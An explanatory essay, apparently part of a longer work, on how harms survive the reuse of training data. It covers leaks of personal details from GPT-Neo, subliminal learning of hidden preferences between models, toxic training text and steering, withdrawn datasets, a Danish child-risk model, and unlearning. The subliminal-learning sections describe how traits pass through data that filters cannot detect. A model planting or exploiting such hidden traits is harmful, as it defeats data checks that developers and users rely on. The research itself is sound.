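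The comparison between Enron's collapse and model collapse is an analogy. Enron did book expected profits as though it had already earned them, so its projections became part of its accounts. But its executives also deceived investors, whereas a model can collapse through sampling error without any deception. The emails themselves cannot cause model collapse in Zimmer's sense, because people wrote them, and human-written text helps to prevent it.

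Zimmer also asks why "theft, scandal, and fraud" lie behind so many prominent training sets. Theft better describes another part of the Pile, Books3, which came from a private file-sharing site without the permission of the books' owners. The fraud at Enron explains why a regulator had the emails, but it has little to do with why reusing the private note is wrong. The staff of the failed startups have much the same complaint, whether or not their employers defrauded anyone.

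## What recycled data carries into new systems

Researchers can test whether a harm stays with data that are reused in a machine learning system. They can check whether a model reveals personal details from its training data or picks up unwanted traits from them, and whether people stop using a dataset after its makers withdraw it.

### Personal details

The Enron emails suit the first test because anyone can compare a model's output with the contents of the Pile. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested three GPT-Neo models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the corpus. Enron's own addresses follow a pattern that a model could guess, so the test covered only outside accounts, like the one behind the private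 note.

Huang and colleagues distinguish between memorising an email address and associating it with its owner. A model has memorised an address if it can produce it when given the training text that precedes it. It associates the address with its owner if someone who has never seen the training data can get the address by asking about that person. Given the preceding text, the largest model produced 8.8 per cent of the addresses and the smallest 1.1 per cent. Without that text, and without being given the address's provider or company, no model got more than 1.24 per cent right. Even that result reflects some memory of the training data, since the same model got only 0.19 per cent right for addresses that were not in it.

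With more help, the largest model reached 37 per cent, but a simple rule that builds addresses from names reached 47 per cent. Huang and colleagues concluded that the risk to any particular person was low. Anyone who has the surrounding text can read the address there without the model. This argument is fair for a public corpus but weaker once a custodian removes a message, because the model may then contain something that has become hard to find elsewhere.

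Social security numbers are more dangerous to leak than email addresses. For *The Secret Sharer* (2018), researchers trained small models on the mail of individual Enron employees who had sent such numbers or credit card details, and found that the models had memorised three of them. But each model was trained on a few megabytes of one person's mail, so a single number made up a far larger share of its training data than it would of the Pile.

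Both studies are now dated. GPT-Neo is tiny by current standards, and its larger versions recalled more, which suggests that the risk grows with size. But developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, and can check a model's output for personal details before anyone sees it. We therefore can't use the 8.8 per cent figure to estimate what a 2026 model would reveal.

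### A preference hidden in numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from data that never mention it, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues named "subliminal learning" in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked the student about its favourite animal.

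Before training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its replies. After training, the figure rose to at most 50.4 per cent with the model's default system prompt, the standing instruction that opens a conversation, and to 97.9 per cent with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. These results required the same prompt in training and testing. With an empty prompt in testing, the student that had reached 97.9 per cent mentioned wolves only 13 per cent of the time. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter, a small add-on that holds what the student learns, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model instead.

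According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues' main condition for subliminal learning is that teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the teacher's bias shifts its choice of numbers arbitrarily, and only a network with nearly the same internal structure will connect that shift with the same bias. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer in either direction between two model families, OLMo and Qwen.

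The newest test shows that the condition is too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared student models with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. They counted the runs in which a student's preference for the animal was stronger than every control's.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
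| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

When the models shared neither starting weights nor data order, 5,010 runs beat every control. Chance would rarely have produced more than 586, so the weak results are not just noise. A preference can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually very faintly. In the Pythia models, the strongest transfers of this kind often came after training so long that the student's general language ability declined. Tang and colleagues also got the effect when they trained a whole small model, contrary to what Nief and colleagues had found.

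To find out where in the numbers the preference was, they then replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each one occurred. The Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. In OLMo models only 5 to 36 per cent remained, and earlier work on larger models had found that shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed the effect. At least in some models, then, the trace consists largely of the teacher using certain numbers a little too often, which a filter that searches the data for wolves will not detect.

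Traits more useful or dangerous than a taste in animals can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on data unrelated to counting letters raised a student model's accuracy at that task from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

This is the best experimental evidence that a trace can survive cleaning, but the data came from models. The effect depends on the two models sharing starting weights, so these results give no reason to think that the Enron emails secretly passed on their authors' habits to GPT-Neo. The risk applies to developers who train models on the output of other models, who also have to worry about model collapse.

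### When toxic text helped

Abusive posts seem a much more obvious source of trouble. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent. They had each version continue prompts from Toxigen, a collection of statements about minorities, and used software to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

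| Treatment after training | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity away from it as the model generates text. Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected. But it also made the toxicity much easier to remove, though this benefit shrank once the share of 4chan text rose above 10 per cent. Weak steering did almost no damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering did a fair amount, and more to the model trained on 4chan text.

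Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few examples of a concept represents it in nearly the same direction as unrelated concepts, so suppressing that concept also affects the others. They call this overlap entanglement and measure it as the largest absolute cosine similarity between one concept's direction and any other's. In a toy model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as they added examples of it. Toxicity was also somewhat easier for a classifier to detect in the internal representations of the language model whose training data included 4chan.

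The study is evidence against discarding all toxic text, but not against the idea that such text leaves a toxic trace. The model had that trace, and suppressing it took further work. Anyone who downloads the untreated model gets the more toxic version, so the outcome depends on what the next user does. The scores also come from Jigsaw's software, so the doubts about its definition of toxicity apply to them too.

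### Datasets after their withdrawal

In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined how well taking down harmful datasets works. They analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets for recognising faces or people. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC had retracted those two datasets. Peng and colleagues found that derivative datasets and models, unclear licences and poor management of datasets could all raise further ethical concerns. The third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, has at least 20 derivatives that incorporate the original data, as Narayanan notes in *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, a post for CITP, a Princeton research centre.

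Withdrawing a dataset closes its maker's download page but doesn't remove derivatives hosted elsewhere under other names. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that went offline in June 2019, after newspaper coverage, but remained freely available along with its derivatives and continued to appear in scientific publications.

Researchers also have professional reasons to keep using old data. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets researchers working on the same task, such as recognising faces, use to compare their methods. Koch (2023), in *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, reports that the analysis covered 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020. Over time, these groups concentrated on fewer datasets, and although they made new ones, they preferred to borrow from other tasks. Datasets created by about 12 institutions accounted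 for at least half of all use. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch explains that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset and still choose the famous one because reviewers will recognise it.

This is data recycling on a large scale, but Koch's concern, unlike Thylstrup's, is that a dataset borrowed from another task may be a bad sample for the new one. Systems built on mostly white and Asian faces, for example, work poorly on Black people, with serious consequences when the police use them. The same photographs might be harmless in a task that they represent well. Koch also states that the study measured borrowing and concentration but did not check whether harm resulted.

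The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset fits Thylstrup's claim about colonial structures better. It contains health data from an Indigenous community in the United States, and programmers have used it thousands of times as a practice exercise. *Data and its (dis)contents* draws on the historian Joanna Radin, who found that taking part in the research had not significantly reduced obesity or diabetes in the community. This looks like an unfair exchange, in which one group supplied the data and others got most of the benefit. Calling the dataset a toxic trace is harder to justify, because a student who practises on it probably doesn't make anybody's health worse.

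### Remains, and ink in a lake

Thylstrup's later work starts from the failure of deletion. In *The Ethics and Politics of Data Sets*, Thylstrup (2022) argues that an ethics of datasets cannot rely only on "linear notions of deletion and accountability". It also needs the concepts of remains, which are what persists of a dataset after deletion, and "response-ability", a spelling that stresses the ability to respond over blame for a past act. Withdrawn datasets that survive in their derivatives fit the concept of remains well. "Remains" also appears in the subtitle of Agostinho and Thylstrup's *Vexed Intimacies* (2024), "Attuning to Remains in Encounters with Datasets". Thylstrup now also leads a project on the nearly opposite problem of data loss.

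In *Politics of data reuse in machine learning systems* (2022), Thylstrup, Hansen and colleagues go further, calling it a fallacy that anyone can follow, contain and control data in machine learning. They propose the term "reuse entanglements" for what happens instead, drawing on the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad, who holds that things do not exist as separate items before they interact. On this view, data, algorithms and their settings shape one another, and people who treat a dataset as a self-contained object to pass along are imposing a boundary. They also connect the theory to Thylstrup's 2019 work, citing it on the politics of treating data as "a wasteland that can be cultivated into new property via algorithmic uses".

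The most memorable evidence is a leaked document in which Facebook privacy engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink and the company's open data systems to a lake. Once the ink is in the water, they asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" But the engineers were describing a company that had let data flow between its systems without barriers, and better records and stricter access could have prevented much of that. The comparison shows that Facebook had lost control of its data, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

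A stronger argument concerns training itself. A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, so each example affects many weights and each weight reflects many examples. Developers then reuse parts of the trained network, such as the early layers of an image model, for new tasks. Thylstrup and colleagues argue that a "residue" of the old images goes with those layers and influences what the model does in the new project. This is a plausible way for a trace to travel without the dataset. They support the argument with theory and examples but do not measure the residue, which could be large in one model and negligible in another.

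### Which records went into the model

Thylstrup's next study, *Citizens' data afterlives* (Ratner and Thylstrup, 2024), gives reason to doubt the bolder claim. It followed RISK, a Danish research project that built a model to help social workers judge which children were in danger. The model was trained on 173,044 referrals about 90,644 children from 2016 and 2017. Denmark had set up the archive of referrals in 2015 after scandals in which municipalities failed to act on sexual abuse, and the minister responsible hoped it would help municipalities examine their own practice. RISK used these records, which were meant for checking on the authorities, to predict what would happen to individual children.

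The researchers knew which kinds of data went into the model because they argued about each one. They left health and education records out of the training data because municipalities could not legally combine these with their own files. They later used some of these records to check the model, by seeing whether children with high scores also had more fractures, damaged teeth or mental illness. Including the excluded records in the training data would have improved the predictions very little.

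They also left ethnicity and gender out of the training data, but used both to test the finished model for bias, because other variables might correlate with them. This supports the idea of entanglement, since ethnicity can influence a model that has no record of it. Limiting what a model learns from can also require using more data to test it. Ratner and Thylstrup call this a "shadow" afterlife for the records.

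The clearest toxic trace in the study concerned age. No Danish register records maltreatment directly, so the model predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home within a year. Older children are placed more often. A bachelor's student who tested the model found that it gave a sexually abused two-year-old a risk score of 7 and a twelve-year-old in the same situation a 10. Because the model was trained on past placement decisions, it underrated the danger to small children. The researchers corrected this by ranking children only against others of the same age.

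An outsider found the trace and the researchers removed its effect on the ranking, which they could not have done if data and model were wholly inseparable. The register's age column made this easier. Text has no such labels for private or abusive passages, so a developer who wants to keep them out of a language model has to find them first. Nobody knows how the corrected model would have treated real families, because the project gave up testing it on live cases amid doubts about its legality.

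### Getting data out again

Filtering before training works when people know what they are looking for. Li and colleagues' clean model never read the 4chan posts, so it could not carry anything from them. An ordinary filter misses the preferences hidden in number lists, but researchers have found ways to trace them. According to one account in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, ignoring the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers removes most of the effect. The same paper uses the changes in a student's weights to identify the trait it acquired, without looking at the training data. This method does not identify the person whose data the trait came from.

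Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model trained on them. If it succeeded completely, the model would behave as if it had never seen the data. Improving the model's behavior is easier. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still bring it out, and asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" such material. Li and colleagues cite later research which found that training a model to behave acceptably bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it. Further training can then restore the toxic output, even by accident.

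There is one situation in which removal is exact. The adapters in Nief and colleagues' experiments use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which computes a layer's weights as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the original weights, which stay fixed. B and A are two small matrices that hold everything the model learns from the new data, r is their rank, which sets their size, and α is a scaling factor. Deleting BA leaves only W₀, which removes the preference for wolves. Nief and colleagues also tried switching the adapter off only at the word "Qwen", the model's name, in the system prompt. In some students, the preference disappeared or became much weaker.

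Whether developers can separate data from a model therefore depends partly on how they build the model. If they train a separate adapter on new data, they can remove that data by deleting the adapter, but they also lose everything else it learned. GPT-Neo's developers trained its original weights on the Pile, so there is no adapter to delete. The sure way to remove the private note would be to retrain the model without it, which nobody is likely to do for one email.
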